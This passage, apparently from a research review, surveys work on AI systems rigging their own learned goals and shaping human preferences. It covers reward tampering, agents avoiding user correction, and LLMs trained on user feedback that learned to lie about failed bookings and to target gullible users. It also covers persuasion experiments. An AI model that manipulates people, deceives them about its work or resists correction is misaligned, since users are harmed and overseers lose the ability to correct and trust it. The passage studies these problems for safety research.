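If the AI adopts whichever ratings match her answer, forcing "screen" guarantees a score of 10. If it aims at the ratings she already has, it learns nothing from a forced answer. The screen would then score 2 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 6. Music would average 3.5, so 6 is the best the AI can do without an honest answer. Compared with getting an honest answer, forcing one gains the AI 2 points in the first case and loses it 2 in the second.

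Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property, calling a learning process unriggable if the goal the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what might happen, doesn't depend on how it acts. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the advice. If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, the child's expected goal is an even mixture of the two careers whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines its career.

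A chess example shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As with the cakes, the averages are fixed, but the agent controls how its goal correlates with another fact, in this case which side it plays.

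A riggable process can lead to worse choices. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that it loses 1 point if it asks its mother. It asks her anyway and scores 9 as a banker, whereas it would have scored 1 as a doctor if it had asked its father. But asking its mother is worse by the standards of both careers, since each reward would be a point higher if the child had asked its father and still become a banker.

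Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid where they could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to avoid them and take the money. This earned 4.9 points under its own scoring because its goal still counted as uncertain. Scored by the answer the parents would have given, it earned −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

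Uninfluenceable learning would prevent this, but it requires designers to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers want to be able to correct an AI later because they make mistakes, but that ability gives the AI a reason to influence the people who correct it.

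### A goal fixed by what would have happened

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a hypothetical. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an AI to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The AI could write the message itself. The designers could instead tell it to maximize the reward that people would have written if nobody had turned it on. The AI could still put a message in the envelope, but doing so wouldn't change what people would have written.

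The general method is to choose a default policy (a rule for how the AI might have acted) and work out what goal the original learning process would have produced under it. For the music student, the goal could be the ratings she would have had next year if the AI had stayed off. If those ratings are 6 and 2, the AI cannot change them by conditioning her, so an hour at the screen still scores 2.

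The method makes learning uninfluenceable under any default policy, but the AI can still end up with a bad goal if the designers choose a bad policy. Suppose the default policy is to condition the student. The AI can't alter the ratings she would have had under that policy, so it can't influence what it learns, but its goal is now based on those ratings, which are 1 for music and 10 for the screen. It has no reason to condition her, yet it will sit her in front of the screen even though she actually rates it at 2.

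In the grid experiment, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the right career. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and expected 5.2 points. Scored by the mother's answer, it averaged only 2.45. If the default policy had led to the father, his answer would have defined the right career instead.

### Paths from an action to the score

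Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to find such incentives. In these diagrams, squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. An agent can use something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from a decision through that thing to a reward. The music student's case has at least three paths:

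- AI's action → how she spends the hour → score
- AI's action → her ratings → score
- AI's action → her ratings → how she spends the hour → score

If designers remove every causal path from an AI's actions to its reward that runs through a person's ratings, the AI has no reason to use those ratings as a means to reward. If a path remains, the AI may have such a reason, but it doesn't necessarily.

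Everitt and colleagues test several agent designs in a game where the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a program that rewards rocks. A user corrects the program if the agent visits her, and the agent can also change the program by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

The agent could instead judge its plans by its current reward program. It would then gain nothing by making the program more generous. But if the agent foresees that a corrected program will change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if no correction would change its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

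With uninfluenceable learning, an AI can plan for corrections without resisting them, either by treating what people say as evidence of their actual wishes or by using a default policy. Under both methods, the AI gains nothing by pushing people towards an easy answer, but it still has a reason to seek information. In the student example, an honest answer raises the AI's average from 6 to 8, so the AI will sacrifice up to 2 points to get one. Everitt and colleagues worry that an AI might forcefully interrogate people to learn what they want.

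Learning from evidence also requires a model of how people's answers depend on their wishes. Nobody observes the wishes directly, so the designers have to supply this model. If they assume every answer is honest, the AI expects a score of 8 however it asks and has no reason to apply pressure. But if it presses her into saying "screen" anyway, perhaps through clumsy wording, it will expect a score of 10 but get 6 on average. The default-policy method avoids this problem, though it may lead the AI to ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy.

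These guarantees also assume that the reward program doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. That is often reasonable for a file on a computer, but it's false for a person's desires, because a student who loves the screen turns it on. The third path therefore remains open even if the AI always scores hours by her original ratings. Suppose she rates music at 6 but is usually too tired to practise and watches the screen instead, for a score of 2. The AI could gain 4 points by giving her a craving for practice.

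In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove this path as well. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. The AI scores an action by the effects it would have if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action. If the student's desires are delicate, the AI calculates how she would spend the hour without the craving, so giving her the craving adds nothing to the score.

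In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. A path-specific agent scores the short way as if he were still standing there, so it goes the long way. But if it pushes him in by accident, it then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, but it means that an AI that accidentally gave the student a taste for the screen would then cater to that taste.

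### No incentive, but still an effect

An AI that has no reason to change people may still change them as a side effect. For example, an assistant might push the man who wants to be a poet into a life he will hate. The assistant doesn't use his change of heart as a means to anything, but its score includes no penalty for causing it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific training, on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that showing people a topic makes them more interested in it. Ordinary training encouraged predictable users to develop even more predictable tastes. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the change in tastes, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even a system that recommended articles at random shifted people's tastes somewhat. An accurate system shifts them faster because it keeps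 showing people the same topics.

Their method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is what they call stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. This is less reassuring if most people get their information from one AI, because the pressure would no longer come from many directions.

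The method also needs an estimate of how a person would have developed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how tastes usually develop, or holding the person's present tastes fixed. All three slowed the change in tastes by similar amounts in their simulation. For plans with more than one step, experiments alone can't generally show how much of a plan's effect comes from changing the person's desires, so designers need either a simulation of the person or assumptions they can't test.

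### What people would have wanted without the AI

A natural default is that the AI does nothing, but this could mean that nobody ever built the AI, that someone switches it off today, or that it keeps running and stays silent. Suppose an AI has managed the music student's timetable for years. If it suddenly fell silent, she might miss her lessons and lose interest in music. If nobody had built it, she might have used a rival company's product. Her ratings could therefore differ depending on which default is used.

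Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of inaction. They acknowledge that this policy is hard to specify in practice, and argue that designers should be especially cautious about influence in cases where the policy is hardest to specify.

Even a well-defined default may be a poor guide. Suppose that without the AI, the student would have spent the next ten years using a commercial recommendation system that conditioned her to love the screen. Because of the AI, she never uses that system and still rates music at 6 and the screen at 2. If the AI aims to satisfy the ratings she would have had without it, it will give her the screen. The designers could add a history condition to exclude hypothetical ratings that came from conditioning, but they would then have to define conditioning after all.

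The hypothetical life may also diverge from the actual one. If the AI introduces the student to a good film teacher, the default gives her new understanding no weight, because she wouldn't have met the teacher without the AI. After twenty years, the hypothetical student may have a different job, a different family and opinions about people the actual student has never met. Starting the default from a recent point would keep the two lives closer. But if designers keep moving that point forward, each new default begins from a person the AI has already influenced.

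### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues' model extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a single reward function scores each move. The extended model adds a person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change both the cognitive state and the state of the world.

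If some policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can follow that policy. Otherwise, someone has to decide which reward functions count. The numbers alone may not be enough to decide this, since they could be the same for the film teacher and the conditioner.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making the decision.

| Notion of alignment | Ratings that count | Main weakness |
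|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she has at the end, for every step | Ignores whatever she wanted before |
| Initial | Those she has at the start, for every step | Holds her to them, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each step without the AI | Gives up improvements that depend on the AI, and can still reward influence |
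| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic | Her present ones, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Needs a defence of that choice, and can still reward influence |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could come to have, each of which must approve | A single objection blocks a policy |

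Under real-time scoring, whether the AI gains by conditioning the student depends on how far ahead it plans. In the ten-year plan with yearly readings, spending the first year conditioning her gained the AI 32 points over simply giving her music. Over two years it would gain nothing, because both options would score 12. Over three years, conditioning would score 22 and giving her music 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of simple cases in which the AI can change a person once and for all. If the best long-run average score is higher with the change than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

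Planning only one step ahead removes this gain but can create another. In their example, clickbait gets an immediate response from a user but leaves him disappointed with later recommendations. An AI that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

Scoring by the initial ratings also has mixed effects. It stops an AI from converting Bob, the man in the conspiracy example, if the AI meets him before he believes in conspiracy theories. But if the AI meets him afterwards, it has to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and convert him again if he loses interest by chance. Retraining the AI on his current ratings might not help, because as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

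The natural-shifts notion uses the ratings a person would have developed without the AI. This can still reward influence, as in the poet's case, because his ambition would have persisted without the AI. The privileged notion has the same problem when it privileges that ambition. Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the privileged notion because it judges everything by one idealized set of wishes. An AI with that goal might therefore change actual people whenever doing so satisfied the idealized wishes.

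Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is unambiguous improvement, which they call ParetoUD. The AI may follow a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction by every set of ratings the person could come to have. Among such policies, the AI must choose one that no other improves on by some ratings without doing worse by others. It could tune the student's piano, if that makes an hour of music slightly better by both her original and her conditioned ratings. It couldn't replace an hour at the screen with an hour of music, because that gains 4 by her original ratings but loses 9 by the conditioned ones.

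The conditioned ratings have this veto even if nobody ever conditions her, because the rule covers every state she could reach. An influencer could exploit this without changing her, by inventing a way to make people hate being healthy. That would add a set of ratings in which medical help scores badly. Leaving out ratings that could come only from manipulation would solve the problem, but again requires a definition of manipulation.

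None of the eight definitions of the best policy avoids unwanted influence in every case while still letting the AI be useful. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition can do so when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without such a definition.

### Training a chatbot to please its users

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots to scoring by final ratings, because people judge a response after reading it. A model can then score well by flattering them or hiding information. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of this in which users give the ratings instead of paid annotators.

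They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. Simulated users supplied the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself generated this feedback, except in the advice conversations described below, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did. Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, in four settings:

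- In therapy conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, rated the model highly for supporting them. It learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of them tried it.
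- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions.

The advice setting comes closest to an AI creating the ratings that reward it. Simulated users who tried smoking had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model gained by persuading them to smoke. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In the booking setting, the model gained mainly by giving the user a false belief, and a user who found out that he had no ticket would presumably withdraw his thumbs up.

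In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to tell these users apart, giving them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. Sound feedback from the other 98% didn't protect them, because the model could score highest by treating the two groups differently. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not say who was gullible.

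Attempts to prevent such behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they formed up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

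Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of behaviour in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by 2026 standards. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much. The experiments show that models can learn to find and exploit this kind of incentive during training. Because the users were simulated, the experiments can't show how many real people would give such ratings, or whether the model's influence on them would last.

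Williams and colleagues did not repeat the training with real users, for ethical and practical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Paid annotators are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A chatbot with access to its users' earlier conversations has the information it would need to identify which users it can manipulate.

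## Experiments on AI and people's attitudes

An AI that changes a person's attitudes before they are idealized may change the result of the idealization. Experiments on real people, unlike those on simulated users, can show how easily attitudes change and how long the changes last. But most of these experiments measure opinions about policies or beliefs about facts, and only a few measure values.

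### Policy opinions and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Relative to this group, AI systems moved opinions 13 or 14 points towards the side they argued for, elite debaters (four of them world champions) 8 points, and professional canvassers 7.

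The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

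The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new bonus and found no detectable effect of either conversation. Even the first result doesn't show why people gave more. They might have come to care more about children, learned what a pound can buy, or felt awkward refusing.

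*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, covered 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained. This is consistent with the 2026 follow-up, in which about 14% remained after a median of ten months, though the models and issues were different. Both figures are for a single conversation about an issue. An AI that people talk to every day might renew the effect before it faded, but neither project tested this.

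### Moral views and values

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. The researchers used these answers to estimate separately how strongly each person rejected causing harm and how strongly they favoured the best overall outcome.

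Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the first inclination and 0.98 in the second, with each group leaning toward its chatbot's inclination. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread.) Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. A second experiment, on 274 Americans, included a group that used no chatbot, and each chatbot strengthened its own inclination relative to that group. These are large effects for a moral outlook. But the follow-up used the same dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered what they had decided.

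In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found changes that lasted two weeks, in 47 people in Hong Kong. Their chatbot argued for leniency if a person had rated an act as very immoral and for strictness if she had rated it as only slightly immoral. It therefore nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where ratings might have moved without it, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more ordinary one next time. The average rating didn't change for acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the average was already near the middle and rises and falls would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that do rule it out. Their study is still weaker evidence than Lyu's, because Lyu's assigned the direction of influence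 at random.

An AI can also shift the values people report without trying to persuade anyone. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to advise strangers facing real dilemmas. Three-quarters first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The rest read a fixed text written by AI. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about how much various goals matter to them.

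The people who had talked to a chatbot gave personal goals 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight, relative to social goals, than the readers did. The change came mainly from values to do with status and success. It was gone by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes. The conversations took longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking may explain part of the change.

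Such a brief shift would matter little if the idealization started from a person's settled outlook, but it could matter a good deal if an AI read her mind just after a conversation. A value reported on a questionnaire is also not the same as a basic desire. A woman who says success is important to her may want it only for the security she expects it to bring, and would stop wanting it if she learned that it brought none.

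### Real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of influence outside experiments. They used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users handing their moral judgements over to the AI, for instance by telling it that they trusted only its ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 a day.

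These are conversations in which the AI could have replaced a person's values with its own. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, but the researchers detected no distorted value judgements.

This is weak evidence that no such cases occurred. The clearest sign would be regret, and Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret following an AI's guidance may never return to say so. Someone whose values had changed completely might feel no regret, like Arneson after taking the pill that also made him delighted to have taken it. Users also gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations in which the AI had the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

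### What better information might undo

An AI can change a person's opinion of a policy without changing what they would want under ideal conditions. If the new opinion rests only on a false belief, full information would reverse it. A single rating of a policy combines what the person expects it to do with how much they care about the results, so researchers can't tell from the rating which of these the AI changed.

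AI models often make inaccurate claims when persuading people, and better information would correct these. In the 2025 project, when Hackenburg and colleagues told a recent version of GPT-4o to persuade people with facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when a partner was misleading them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with their sense that the partner had made things up.

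An AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on false claims. Instructing one model to invent evidence made it less accurate but not detectably more persuasive. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Much of the change in opinion might therefore remain if the false claims were removed.

If an AI changed a person's mind with true claims, she might keep her new opinion even with full information. But the AI may only have brought her actual opinion closer to the preference she would have reached anyway with full information. It has changed her idealized preference only if full information would now lead her to a different preference than it would have without the AI.

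Lyu's results are harder to attribute to missing facts, because a moral dilemma states its facts in advance. A person who has come to care more about rules and less about consequences has no obvious mistake to correct. But she has heard a chatbot argue only one side, and hearing the other might reverse the change.

Telling people about an influence may not be enough to remove it. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes and warnings did not reduce the effect, although a warning gives people far less than full information.

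Fading is also no substitute for reflection. A person may return to her old opinion because she has forgotten good arguments against it, which her fully informed self would remember.

### A test for influence that survives idealization

The direct test would push people in opposite directions and then idealize them all in the same way, as far as an experiment can:

1. Measure how much participants want something, preferably something they want for its own sake, and assign them at random to two groups.
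2. Have an AI try to strengthen the desire in one group and weaken it in the other, then measure it again.
3. Give everyone the same information. This should include the best arguments on both sides, corrections of any false claims, and a full account of what the AI was trying to do.
4. Allow several weeks for deliberation, and measure the desire a third time.

Suppose the average rating is 50 at first, and the AI moves one group to 60 and the other to 40. The result that matters is how much difference remains between the groups, not whether they return to 50.

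| Average ratings after information and deliberation | Remaining difference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 | The influence has gone |
| 70 and 70 | 0 | The influence has gone, and the information has changed everyone's mind |
| 56 and 44 | 12 | 60% of the influence survives |

Two more groups should receive the same opposing influences and then wait equally long without the information. Otherwise the researchers could mistake the ordinary fading of an influence for the effect of being well informed. An idealization that starts from the day of the influence and adds the facts at once would leave no time for that fading.

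The test would also need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining difference of 2 points, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Adjusting for people's first ratings would reduce that number. The researchers should vary the order of the information within each group, since it might affect the result.

No experiment can give people full information, so any difference that remains might still disappear if they learned more. But it would show that a realistic attempt at idealization had failed to remove the influence. Finding no difference would be reassuring about the kind of influence tested, but not about a much more persuasive AI.

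### How close existing experiments come

Lyu and colleagues carried out the first half of this test, but they did not then give both groups the same arguments.

The nearest thing to the whole test concerns factual beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it, with the side chosen at random. Afterwards, the researchers told participants when the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first two experiments, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 changed as follows:

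| Change from the starting belief | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| The same people after the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After the AI argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The correction more than reversed the increase in belief. By subtraction, it also reduced the difference between the two groups from about 26 points to 6 in the first experiment, and from about 25 to 10 in the second. The remaining difference can't count as influence that survives full information, because the groups had received different information. One had heard a full case against the theory, while the other had heard a case for it and then a rebuttal. Learning that an AI had lied to them may also have made people more sceptical than the facts alone would have.

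In the fourth experiment, which used four newer models, Costello and colleagues measured belief after corrections in both groups. The corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for a theory but preserved the effect of arguing against it. This is what one would hope for if better information favours the truth, and it resembles how the student recovered from her false belief that practising damages her hearing.

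However, the corrections dealt mainly with false claims, and an AI can mislead people without making any. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, it still raised belief in it by 4.6 points, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Undoing this kind of influence requires supplying the missing context, since there may be no false statement to retract.

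Participants also gave their final answers immediately after the correction, so they had no time to think it over or forget it. It is uncertain how long such corrections last. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), chatbots reduced belief in new conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Some analyses showed reduced belief in other conspiracy theories one to two months later, but others did not.

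Lyu's experiment would bear much more directly on the question about values if it included a correction stage. Both groups could read the best arguments from both chatbots, learn how the researchers had instructed each one, and judge new dilemmas a few weeks later.
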